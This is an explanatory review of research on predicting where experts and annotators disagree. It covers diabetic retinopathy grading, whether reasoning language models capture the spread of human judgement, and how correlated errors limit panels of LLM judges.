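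Doctors often disagree about these grades. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) cite kappas between 0.40 and 0.65 in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. They also looked at 193 cases where the majority of three ophthalmologists differed from a consensus of retina specialists. The ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, in 36% of these cases. Artefacts such as dust spots on the lens had caused the error in another 20%. Faint bulges and dust spots are visible in the photograph, so a model might learn that they tend to divide doctors.

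About 65% of the photographs that Raghu and colleagues used for training had only one grade. Of the photographs with at least three grades, less than half got the same grade from every doctor, and a quarter had two grades at least two steps apart. The researchers wanted to predict such disagreements for new patients, so that a clinic could get second opinions on the photographs most likely to need them.

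### Two ways to predict a disagreement

The indirect method starts with a classifier that predicts the diagnosis. Suppose three doctors grade a photograph mild, mild and moderate. The classifier is trained to predict two thirds mild and one third moderate. For a new photograph, it might output 60% mild, 30% moderate and 10% none. The method's forecast of disagreement is the probability that two grades drawn independently from this distribution would differ, which is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54.

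The direct method applies the same formula to the doctors' actual grades before any training. Grades of mild, mild and moderate give a disagreement score of 1 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 0.44. Raghu and colleagues labelled a photograph as disputed if its score was above 0.3, so a photograph with five or fewer grades counted as disputed if the doctors disagreed at all. They then trained a model to predict this label, rather than a diagnosis, from the photograph. Another version used the variance of the grades to pick out wider disagreements. Training on the raw scores instead of a yes-or-no label gave a lower AUC, 0.763 compared with 0.781.

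Training a network directly to predict disagreement requires photographs with more than one grade, and there were too few of these to train a large network well. Raghu and colleagues therefore first trained a diagnostic classifier on the whole collection. They then removed its output layer and trained a small network to predict disagreement from the internal representation the classifier had learned.

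### Why the indirect method overestimates disagreement

Raghu and colleagues published the paper in 2019 under a new title, *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, and proved in that version that the indirect method is biased upwards. The proof assumes that doctors grade using full information, while the model receives only a reduced version of it, such as a lower-resolution copy of the photograph. The reduced version doesn't help predict the grades once the full information is known. The proof also compares ideal predictors, which make the best possible use of the information they receive.

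The last assumption is that the measure of disagreement is concave, which means that two groups' pooled opinions show at least as much disagreement as the groups do on average. For example, if everyone in one group says "mild" and everyone in the other says "moderate", there is no disagreement within either group, but the pooled opinions are split. The formula above is concave, as are variance and entropy.

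Suppose 2,000 patients each have an eye scan graded by two doctors. Half the patients are borderline, and a doctor is equally likely to call each one mild or moderate. The other 1,000 have a decisive detail that doctors can see but that is too small to show up in the model's copy of the scan. Doctors all call 500 of these patients mild and the other 500 moderate.

| | Classifier's output | Indirect forecast of a split | Actual rate of splits |
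|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 borderline patients | 50% mild, 50% moderate | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 patients with a hidden detail | 50% mild, 50% moderate | 50% | 0% |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated about the diagnosis in both groups. But for the patients with a hidden detail, it outputs 50% because it lacks that detail, and the indirect method treats this uncertainty as disagreement among doctors. The method therefore forecasts 1,000 splits when there will be only about 500. It also gives every patient the same forecast, so its AUC is 0.5.

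Suppose the model's copies differ in a way that reveals which group a patient belongs to. A direct model would learn from past grades that doctors split on half of the borderline patients and none of the others, and its AUC would be about 0.83. If the copies did not reveal the group, the model would forecast a 25% chance of disagreement for every patient, which is the right average, but its AUC would again be 0.5. The theorem guarantees that an ideal direct predictor has the right average, but it does not guarantee that the predictor can tell disputed cases from undisputed ones.

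The size of the bias depends on how much doctors' opinions vary among patients who look the same to the model. It equals the sum, over all grades, of the variance across those patients in the share of doctors who would give each grade. Among patients with a hidden detail, the share saying "mild" is 0 for half and 1 for the other half, so its variance is 0.25. The variance for "moderate" is also 0.25, and the sum is 0.5, which matches the gap in the table. Among borderline patients, the shares don't vary, so there is no bias.

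*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) offers another way to separate the two groups. The researchers train a model on pairs of answers to the same question and show it one answer before it predicts the other. For a borderline patient, one doctor's grade wouldn't help the model predict the other's, but for a patient with a hidden detail, it would reveal the other grade, so the model should copy it. How much a well-calibrated model's predictions improve when it sees the first answer therefore measures how much information it lacks. The researchers proved this for calibrated models in general and tested it on tasks including everyday images that many people had labelled, but not on medical grades.

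### What the experiments found

The table gives the AUC of the best indirect model and the best direct model on each test. The first two rows use photographs held out from the main collection. The others use a separate set in which each photograph had about 20 specialist grades and an adjudicated grade, which a group of experts agreed on after discussion.

| What the model had to predict | Best indirect | Best direct |
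|---|---|---|
| Whether doctors' grades would differ | 0.760 | 0.781 |
| Whether the grades would have a high variance | 0.706 | 0.748 |
| Whether the specialists' most common grade would match the adjudicated one | 0.790 | 0.810 |
| The same, where the most common grade was "none" | 0.813 | 0.846 |
| Whether the specialists and the adjudicated grade would match on referral | 0.855 | 0.862 |

The direct models scored higher in every comparison, by one to four points. Raghu and colleagues compared the methods fairly, since the indirect method's score of 0.760 comes from a version that used the same pretrained representation and a calibration step. Without them it scored 0.734. Every direct model also beat every indirect one on the adjudicated photographs, even though the specialists who graded these agreed with one another much more often than the doctors who graded the training photographs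 did.

Doctors can agree with one another without matching the adjudicated grade. If all the specialists miss the same microaneurysm, they agree but are wrong by the adjudicated standard. Such errors were common in a study by Krause and colleagues, where the majority of three retina specialists missed 11.9% of the cases of moderate or worse disease that the same specialists identified after discussion. A model that predicts these errors could help patients more than one that predicts disagreement, but the last three rows are only indirect evidence about disagreement.

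Raghu and colleagues also ranked the adjudicated photographs by the average distance between the individual grades and the adjudicated grade. The direct model's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with this ranking, and the best indirect model's had 0.66. Ranking the photographs by the variance of two doctors' grades gave a correlation of only 0.46. It took five doctors' grades to reach 0.68, so the direct model identified difficult photographs about as well as five doctors' grades did.

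The test closest to the clinical aim was less favourable to direct training. Each photograph started with one grade, and the models were used to choose which photographs would get a second. When 20% of the photographs could be chosen, the better indirect and direct models led to correct referral decisions for 82.8% to 84.1% of the patients who needed referral, compared with 75.0% when the photographs were chosen at random. An indirect model scored highest, but the differences between the models were within the margin of error.

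This test also covered only patients who needed a referral, and it counted a patient as referred if either grade called for one. A second grade could therefore correct a missed case but never count as a false alarm. The results show that predicted disagreement is a good guide to where a second opinion will catch missed disease, but the test didn't measure how many healthy patients those second opinions would send to a specialist.

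The theorem probably explains only part of why direct training worked better. In a simulation, Raghu and colleagues generated labels using only the data the models were given, so no hidden information could bias an ideal classifier. The direct model still did better, with an AUC of 0.942 against 0.914 when each item had two labels. Its task was simpler, since it had to learn one yes-or-no answer while the classifier had to learn the probabilities of 15 classes.

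It is unclear how much information was hidden from the model in the eye scans. Krause and colleagues had doctors grade photographs at full resolution, and note that a microaneurysm may take up one pixel or less at 299 by 299 pixels. But their model gained little from resolutions above about 450 by 450, and Raghu and colleagues used photographs that were 587 by 587. AUC can't be used to work this out either, since it doesn't depend on whether the forecasts were too high.

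Raghu and colleagues also trained a direct model on the classifier's final scores instead of its internal representation. This model's AUC was 0.759, about the same as the indirect method's, which suggests that the representation contains signs of disagreement that the scores leave out.

### What this implies for judge models

Most judge models learn even less about disagreement than the diagnostic classifier, which learned from the share of doctors giving each grade. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) notes that judges usually have one reference label per item, often the most common human answer. The dominant training method gives a judge a reward of 1 if its final verdict matches this label and 0 otherwise, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The judge therefore earns the same reward for choosing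 the majority's answer whether 60% or 100% of experts chose it.

The indirect method forecasts disagreement from such a judge's confidence, and missing knowledge can have the same effect as missing pixels. A judge that hasn't learned the norm about battery efficiencies above 100% may assign a 50% probability that a criticism of them is significant. The formula turns this into a 50% chance of a split, although nearly all battery specialists would agree. Kim and colleagues avoided this step by prompting GPT-5.4 to predict the joint verdict directly, but the model had no training on past verdicts, so it had to infer from general knowledge where scientists would differ.

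Some newer methods train judges to match the whole spread of human ratings. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) does this by adjusting a judge's internal representation while leaving its weights unchanged. With one small model, this matched human ratings more closely than the best method that only corrected the judge's outputs, which fits the finding that a classifier's final scores lose information. But the judge still predicts a distribution of labels, so calculating the chance of disagreement from it is still the indirect method. That estimate will be too high wherever the judge can't identify the label the experts agree on.

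### Why expert review rarely has the data

Direct training needs many items that at least two experts have labelled independently. The number of items matters more than the number of labels per item. Two labels can be enough because, although two experts often agree by chance on a contested item, these chance agreements average out over many similar items. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) states that fine-tuning a model on text requires thousands of items with repeated human labels.

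Medical imaging can sometimes meet this requirement, but it takes a lot of expert time. Sharma and colleagues recruited 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, who produced 103,592 readings for a chest X-ray dataset. At the reported average of 6.9 minutes per reading, that is about 11,900 hours of work, though the readers also had to explain their reasoning aloud. The model trained on these readings still overestimated the average rate of disagreement, so direct training does not guarantee unbiased forecasts.

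Peer review produces far fewer repeated labels because referees write their own criticisms and don't usually rate each other's. Kim and colleagues estimate that only about 26% of one referee's criticisms also appear in another referee's report on the same paper. When a criticism is missing from the other report, we can't tell whether that referee disagreed with it, thought it too minor to mention or didn't notice the problem.

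Researchers therefore have to pay separately for repeated labels. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study rated about eight criticisms per hour, so having two scientists rate each of 5,000 criticisms would take about 1,200 hours of work. The 908 criticisms that two scientists have already rated come from 27 papers, so a model trained on them might learn which papers had a strict rater instead of which criticisms specialists disagree about.

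## Whether longer reasoning helps models predict the spread of human judgement

Few fields have enough repeated expert labels to train a dedicated predictor of disagreement, so most projects would have to use a general-purpose language model. Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, which has made them much better at mathematics and programming. This reasoning might also help them predict disagreement, since they can use it to consider how different people would see the same item.

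Two studies from 2025 cast doubt on whether longer reasoning helps models predict the spread of human judgement, though both results are less general than they first appear. One found that reasoning models were worse than ordinary chat models at estimating how votes split on highly disputed texts. The other found that a model overestimated scientists' confidence more when it reasoned for longer.

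### Sixty ways of asking

Jingwei Ni and colleagues published *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* in March 2026, after releasing a first version in 2025. They asked models to predict what share of annotators would give a text a particular label.

The study used five datasets. One contains posts from the social network Gab, which annotators labelled as hate speech or not. Three come from a collection of Reddit comments, labelled for whether they express a positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. The fifth records people's preferences between chatbot answers. At least four people labelled each item. Most of them were not experts, so the study is about ordinary readers' opinions and its findings may not apply to specialists.

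The prompts contained the annotators' own guidelines. They also told the models to consider how ambiguous wording or cultural context might lead people to disagree. The researchers then varied four things:

- **Reasoning.** A chat model answered immediately, the same chat model reasoned step by step first, or a reasoning model answered.
- **Size.** The models had between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters, in five sizes.
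- **Examples.** The prompt either included five texts with their actual vote shares or did not.
- **Probabilities.** The model either stated the share itself, or the researchers asked for a label ten times and counted the answers.

This makes 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 60 setups. Developers had tuned the chat models by rewarding answers that people preferred. The largest reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, had instead learned mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The four smaller reasoning models learned by imitating R1's written reasoning, without this reinforcement learning. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

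### Two measures that can disagree

If a share p of annotators says yes to a text, the variance of their labels is p(1 − p), which is half the chance that two randomly chosen annotators disagree. Annotators are therefore most likely to disagree on the texts with the highest variance.

Variance correlation compares the actual variance of each text with the variance implied by the model's predicted share. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Distributional distance is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares, so lower is better. The two measures can rank predictors differently, as in this invented example with three posts.

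| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Average distance | Variance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share saying yes | 30% | 40% | 50% | | |
| Predictor A | 50% | 40% | 30% | 0.13 | −0.85 |
| Predictor B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.98 |

Predictor A is closer to the actual shares but predicts the least disagreement on the post that divides people most. Predictor B underestimates every share but ranks the posts correctly, so it would be better for deciding which post needs a second opinion. But because predictions of 20% and 80% imply the same variance, a predictor could have a perfect variance correlation while always predicting the wrong majority.

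Small panels also limit how high the correlation can go, because four annotators will often agree by chance on a post that would divide a larger group. Even a model that predicted the larger group's split exactly would therefore score well below 1.

Ni and colleagues used both measures on 1,000 randomly chosen texts per dataset. They also chose 200 highly disputed texts per dataset, on which at least two annotators had dissented and the minority had cast between a third and half of the votes. They used only the distance on these texts, because the variance hardly differs between them.

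### Stated shares beat repeated sampling

Asking the model to state the share worked far better than counting its sampled answers. Stated shares had the higher variance correlation in 95% of 120 matched comparisons. They were also closer to the actual shares in 92.5% of comparisons on random texts and 98.3% on disputed texts. For example, when a 14-billion-parameter chat model answered immediately, the variance correlation on hate speech was 0.44 for stated shares and 0.14 for sampled shares.

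Part of this advantage comes from the wording of the question. When sampling, the researchers asked which label most annotators would choose. Suppose a model estimates that 30% of annotators would call a post hateful. It can answer 0.3 when asked for the share, but if asked ten times for the majority's label, it should answer "not hateful" every time, which gives an estimate of 0%. Asking the model to answer as one randomly chosen annotator would have been a fairer test of sampling.

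Sampling was better at finding the majority label, which fits this explanation. The same explanation may account for Chandak and colleagues' finding that the spread of a model's repeated answers was unrelated to how divided physicians were.

### What the reasoning models did differently

On the most disputed texts, reasoning models outperformed chat models of the same size in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Step-by-step prompting did help the chat models, bringing their predictions closer to the actual shares in 70% of comparisons on disputed texts and 72% on random ones. By a count of the published scores, it also raised variance correlation in 32 of 50 comparisons.

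The 18% sounds worse than it is, because the reasoning models apparently had to beat two other methods at once to win. Ni and colleagues report that they won 40% of comparisons on variance correlation for random texts. The published scores reproduce this figure if a win means beating the chat model both when it answered immediately and when it reasoned step by step first. If all three methods were equally good, each would win a third of these comparisons. Against each method separately, the reasoning models beat the immediate answers in 36 of 50 comparisons and the step-by-step answers in 26 of 50.

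On disputed texts, step-by-step chat models still did clearly better than reasoning models, with a lower average distance between predicted and actual shares on all five datasets. But always guessing 50% would have beaten both. The actual shares on these texts all lie between a third and two thirds, so that guess would never be off by more than 0.17. Without examples in the prompt, the average distance was 0.19 to 0.24 for step-by-step chat models and 0.22 to 0.26 for reasoning models.

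When researchers test models on texts selected for being disputed, a model can score well by answering close to 50%, whether or not it can recognise a dispute. The chat models may have done better simply because they predicted more disagreement everywhere. In a sample of posts on which R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 diverged most, V3 predicted the higher variance 87.5% of the time. On random texts, where people mostly agree, the reasoning models were more accurate, with 62% of wins on distance. Variance correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of predicted disagreement, and on that measure the difference between the two kinds of model was not statistically significant.

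Ni and colleagues read 40 of the models' answers to look for an explanation. In 85% of cases, the answer from the reasoning model, R1, focused on the written guidelines, as though every annotator would apply them the same way, while the answer from the chat model, V3, covered how people from different backgrounds might react. When a post attacked "the left", R1's answer was that a political group is not a protected group, so annotators would agree that the post was not hate speech. V3's answer included the possibility that people on the left would find it offensive. The researchers suggest that training on problems with one right answer may make models less able to represent several defensible ones.

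This is plausible, but the 40 cases came from posts on which the two models differed sharply, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Considering many viewpoints could also mislead a model. For a post that read only "DEFEND EUROPA", a chat model that reasoned step by step predicted that 60% of annotators would call it hate speech and its reasoning counterpart predicted 30%, but none did. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake about scientists when it gave too much weight to objections that a second reader could have raised but didn't.

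The amount of reasoning mattered less than the kind of model. To make the reasoning models reason for longer, the researchers replaced the marker that ends the reasoning with the word "Wait", once or twice. Most results improved slightly, but few of the changes were statistically significant. Including examples in the prompt raised variance correlation on hate speech in 80% of comparisons but made the predicted shares less accurate in every comparison on chatbot preferences. Larger models were usually better, though they improved more reliably at predicting the majority label than at predicting how people divided.

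### Small models trained on people's votes

Ni and colleagues also trained two much smaller language models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, to predict the vote shares directly, using 2,000 texts each for hate speech and emotions and 1,250 for chatbot preferences. The table gives variance correlations on the random texts. The first three columns of results are averages over the five model sizes, using stated shares and no examples.

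| Dataset | Chat, immediate | Chat, step by step | Reasoning | Best single result, any prompted model | Better of the two trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Positive emotion | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Negative emotion | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Chatbot preferences | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

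The differences between the three ways of prompting are small compared with the gain from training on votes. On four of the five datasets, a small trained model beat the best of 30 prompted results, even though that best result partly reflects luck. Raghu and colleagues likewise got their best forecasts for eye scans by training on past disagreements.

Chatbot preferences are the exception. The trained models could barely identify which items were disputed, yet on the most disputed ones their predicted shares were off by only 0.09 to 0.11, much less than those of any prompted model. A model that answered close to 50% for every item would produce the same combination, which is another reason not to rely on distance alone.

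### Predicting how confident scientists said they were

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested models on the judgement of scientists rather than ordinary readers. They took statements from the latest reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), removed the confidence label the scientists had attached to each, and asked models to guess it.

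IPCC authors base these labels on two judgements. They rate the evidence for a statement as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, from very low to very high, but the panel's guidance gives no formula for combining them. The reports mostly leave out statements with very low confidence, so the models had to choose among the other four levels.

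A confidence label is therefore not a record of how experts voted. Low confidence might mean that there is little evidence and everyone reads it the same way, or that there is a lot and they read it differently. The scientists also chose each label together, and a group can agree that confidence is low, just as physicians grading health answers could agree that a medical question was open. Guessing the label tests whether a model knows how sure a field is. This is related to predicting a split between two experts, and easy to confuse with it, but is not a good substitute for it.

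Lacombe and colleagues tested the models on 300 statements. To measure the direction of the errors, they numbered the levels from 0 for low to 3 for very high and subtracted the actual level from the predicted one. A model that guessed one level too high on a quarter of the statements and was right on the rest would have an average error of +0.25.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Average error in levels |
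|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% | +0.03 |
| Small model trained on other IPCC statements | 53.7% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | +0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, best reasoning budget | 45.0% | +0.27 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model without long reasoning | 45.0% | +0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.7% | +0.23 |
| Three people without climate expertise | 36.2% | |

The best reasoning model was right on 11 more of the 300 statements than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each score has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so this is weak evidence that reasoning helped. A small model trained on labelled examples again did better than any model without search. No climate scientist attempted the task, so nobody knows how well an expert could infer the label from one sentence taken out of its chapter.

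Nearly all the models overestimated the scientists' confidence, mostly on statements with low or medium confidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a model can have an average error near zero and still be inaccurate. Llama 3 8B had an average error of −0.001 but was right only 41.1% of the time. The models gave no probabilities for their guesses, so "calibration" in the paper means how well the guesses matched the scientists' confidence, not how well the models' own confidence matched the outcomes.

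### More reasoning and more information

Lacombe and colleagues then varied how much text Gemini 2.5 Flash could write while reasoning. Beyond a modest length, more reasoning stopped improving the results and then made them worse, and the model overestimated the scientists' confidence even more. They conclude that models need more information rather than more reasoning.

They checked this on a second set of expert labels, from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which groups chemicals and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Group 1 is carcinogenic to humans, 2A probably carcinogenic, 2B possibly carcinogenic, 3 not classifiable and 4 probably not carcinogenic. The groups don't measure the size of the danger, so processed meat is in Group 1 along with tobacco smoking.

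The paper reports 60% to 66% for this test, apparently the accuracy. That looks much better than the climate result, but almost half of the 1,053 entries on IARC's list are in Group 3, so always answering "not classifiable" would be right nearly half the time. The classifications are also widely published, so a model may have memorized that IARC calls benzene carcinogenic without assessing the evidence.

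Web search raised accuracy on the climate statements from 48.7% to 89.3%, by far the largest effect in the study. Lacombe and colleagues attribute this to the relevant evidence the model retrieved. But the IPCC's reports are online, and they print the confidence label in brackets directly after each statement, so a model that searched for the statement could have found the answer. The result would be more convincing if the researchers had blocked the IPCC's reports and pages quoting them, as Kim and colleagues blocked the publishers' websites. They could also use statements from a new report before its publication.

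The harm from longer reasoning is harder to dismiss, but the budget test covered only one model. The result also differs from that of Ni and colleagues, who found that forcing models to keep thinking changed little. Longer reasoning may do harm because models respond to a confident-sounding scientific statement by listing reasons in its favour, which makes the statement seem better established the longer they reason. Asking models specifically for gaps in the evidence would test this.

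### Do the results hold for newer models?

No published study seems to have repeated either experiment with the strongest models of late 2026. Several papers from that year test parts of these experiments. Their results weaken the case against reasoning, but models still generally have difficulty predicting the spread of human judgement.

Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared seven open reasoning models before and after reasoning. Ni and colleagues had also tested two of the seven, both imitators of R1. Most items concerned the logical relation between two sentences, and each had 100 human votes. The researchers computed each model's probabilities from the weight it put on each possible answer. These probabilities were closer to the human vote shares after reasoning in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, and both exceptions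 involved the same model.

Chen and colleagues also gave models reasoning that other models had written. This reasoning accounted for about 99% of the variation in accuracy, because models nearly always adopted its conclusion. But on one of the three datasets, it accounted for only 9% of the variation in the distance between the models' probabilities and the human votes, while the identity of the model reading it accounted for 83%. The reasoning determined which answer the models ranked first but had much less influence on how they divided the remaining probability. This may be why forcing a model to think longer has so little effect on its estimate of how people will split.

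The length of a model's reasoning may help predict where human judgements vary, even if its conclusion does not. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compared people's and models' ratings of how likely various conclusions were. People often chose the middle of the scale, while models mostly stayed near the ends, and asking models to adopt different personas did not produce a human-like spread. But most models tended to write longer chains of reasoning on items where human ratings varied more. A project could record this length with no extra work, although a correlation alone doesn't show how well length would identify disputed items.

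Newer small models also did poorly when researchers sampled their answers. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each label 2,000 of the Reddit comments about emotions 40 times. The correlation between the spread of a model's answers and the spread of the human labels was between 0.20 and 0.24 for the four models, and 0.47 for a small model trained on the collection. That model's advantage may be overstated, since it could have seen some of the test comments in training.

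The untrained models were often wrong even about comments on which all annotators agreed, so some of their failure had nothing to do with disagreement. They matched people best on emotions with obvious verbal signs, such as gratitude and love, and worst on approval and realisation, which depend more on context. Inoshita and colleagues did not ask the models to state what share of annotators would choose each label. That method worked for Ni and colleagues, so these models might do better with it. *CAREBench* (2026), which covers people's appraisals of emotional situations, found that adding relevant reasoning to the prompt brought models closer to the distribution of human ratings, but they remained well below human level at reproducing where people disagreed.

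*Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-Judges to Human Judgment Distribution* (Steindl and colleagues, September 2026) presents NAPHA, a method for correcting a judge's predicted distribution after the fact. NAPHA trains three small networks on human ratings and chooses between them according to how spread out the judge's prediction is. Lyu and colleagues built their own version of NAPHA and tested it on 14 benchmarks with an older 7-billion-parameter judge, using the judge's internal probabilities instead of its stated ones. Their measure of distance from the human ratings runs from 0, a perfect match, to 0.83, the worst score. NAPHA reduced the average distance from 0.565 to 0.449, and a variant that used the logarithms of the probabilities reached 0.396.

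A much cruder correction did slightly better than either. It uses only the judge's preferred label, which it replaces with the average human ratings for past items that received the same label. On a five-point scale, this allows only five different forecasts, so it can't distinguish a disputed item from an undisputed one with the same label. It still reduced the distance to 0.393, achieving about four fifths of the improvement from Lyu and colleagues' own method, which reached 0.352. Most of the gap between this judge and people was therefore a general mismatch in how the judge used the scale, which could be corrected without knowing which items people would dispute.

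## Using disagreement among models as a sign of disagreement among experts

To find where experts would disagree, projects often run several models on the same item, or one model several times, instead of asking a model to predict where they will. If the answers differ, they treat that as a sign that experts would disagree too. This is inexpensive and needs no expert labels, but it works only if models and experts disagree about the same items, and the evidence for that is mixed.

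### Models agree where scientists do not

The three judge models in the Nature-family study rated every criticism themselves before predicting the scientists' joint verdict, so their ratings show how a panel of models would behave. Kim and colleagues compared all pairs of raters and found that the gap between models and scientists was widest on significance.

| Pair of raters | Agreement on significance | AC1 |
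|---|---|---|
| Two models | 85% to 89% | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| A model and a scientist | 54% to 65% | 0.43 to 0.55 |
| The two scientists | 59.9% | 0.44 |

The scientists disagreed about the significance of 298 of the 743 criticisms that both accepted as correct, or 40%. Two models disagreed only 11% to 15% of the time. Whenever three models are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs disagree, so these rates imply that all three models gave the same rating to at least 80% of the criticisms. Even if every split among the models had fallen on one of the 298 disputed criticisms, the models would still have been unanimous on about half of them. (These figures are approximate, because each model rated significance only for the criticisms it accepted.)

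Kim and colleagues suggest that the models share a standard that doesn't fully match the human one. The difference may be that the models call criticisms "significant" more often than the scientists do. The models' published agreement rates and AC1 values imply that they gave a single label to roughly 85% of the criticisms they accepted. That label must have been "significant", because a model that used either of the other two labels that often could not have matched the scientists more than half the time. The scientists chose "significant" for only 53% to 60%.

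Much of the models' consensus therefore seems to come from a shared tendency to label valid criticisms significant. Three models with this tendency will usually all label a criticism significant even when it divides specialists evenly, and a user who relied on them would conclude that experts agree.

The models agree with one another more than the scientists do, but the AC1 values in the table exaggerate the difference because the models' labels were so lopsided. Scott's pi is about 0.5 for pairs of models and 0.3 for the scientists.

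Models also tended to agree with each other more than physicians did on the 50 ethical dilemmas in the study by Chandak and colleagues. Pairs of models chose the same option in 60% to 92% of the dilemmas, pairs of physicians in 38% to 82%, and model-physician pairs in 28% to 76%. The ranges overlap, so whether models agree more than physicians depends partly on which models are compared. The two most similar models chose different options in only four dilemmas, although physicians were substantially divided on 24.

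### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel can be unanimous because an item is clear or because its members make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much these shared mistakes matter. Nine models from seven developers judged the logical relation between the sentences in 1,000 pairs. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when its answer differed from the majority label.

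The first step is to calculate how strongly two models' errors are correlated. Suppose each model is wrong on 30 of 100 items. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 9. If they are both wrong on 17 instead, the correlation is (0.17 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.38.

The second step converts the average correlation into an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the panel's. For k judges with average correlation r, it is k / (1 + (k − 1)r). Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

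Correlation between models makes panels unanimous too often. Suppose 60% of people would choose one of two labels. Nine independent voters from this group would all agree only 1% of the time. But if the nine formed two independent blocs, each always voting together, they would all agree 52% of the time, as often as two independent voters would.

Kohli's panel was unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if the errors had been independent. The spread of the models' votes rose with the spread of the human votes, but the correlation was only 0.30, so a split among the models was a weak sign that people were divided.

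Human errors are correlated too, since some items are hard for everyone. Kohli drew ten of the 100 human labels for each item and estimated that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models.

Choosing models from different developers barely helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different developers and 0.44 between models from the same developer. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference, and having the models reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

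Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of chatbot answers where one answer was known to be better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.41 independent ones. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models were worth 3.75 independent votes on the same pairs, although they were right only 63% of the time on average.

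Models' errors were more independent in panels that mixed strong and weak models. Six frontier models were worth 1.88 independent votes, and adding five judges based on the smaller models raised this to 3.83. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (93.3%). Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of votes does not predict accuracy. This number also doesn't indicate how well a panel forecasts expert disagreement, since a weak model may dissent only because it misunderstood the item.

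Unanimity among models still gives some information about expert judgment. In Afrasyab's test of medical answers with missing information, four judge models from different companies all called 31 responses appropriate. One clinician agreed on 84% of these and a stricter one on 74%. Neither clinician called any of the six responses that all the models rejected appropriate. The samples are small, but they suggest that a unanimous panel is better evidence than a single judge, though not a reliable sign that clinicians would agree.

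### Why averaging more judges has limits

Models can agree with one another only as much as people do and still agree less with people. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five judge models with three people who had rated the same 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. On linguistic acceptability, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.36 with one another, the same as the people's. But the correlation between a model and a person was only 0.21.

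Mukherjee and colleagues explain this geometrically. They treat each rater's scores as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between those raters' scores. An angle of 0° means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 90° means they are unrelated. Each model's arrow has a part it shares with the other models and a part of its own. Averaging several models cancels out their individual parts, so the average moves towards the shared part. If the shared part points away from the human ratings, adding more models will not correct it.

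To compare models with people fairly, the researchers set aside one person at a time and measured the angle separating that person, and the models, from the average of the other two people. A smaller angle means a closer match to that average.

| Quality rated | One model | Average of five models | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 51.2° | 56.4° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 67.6° | 64.4° |
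| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 65.5° | 63.8° |

On task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can check, the average of two models came closer to the other people than one person did. On the other two qualities, even the average of five models did not. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of such models would, but that goes beyond their data. Their extrapolation assumes that each added model brings about 60% of the previous improvement. Under the standard formula for averaging equally correlated scores, the improvements shrink more slowly, and about nine similar models would match one person on hallucinations. With more models, the angle would level off near 61°.

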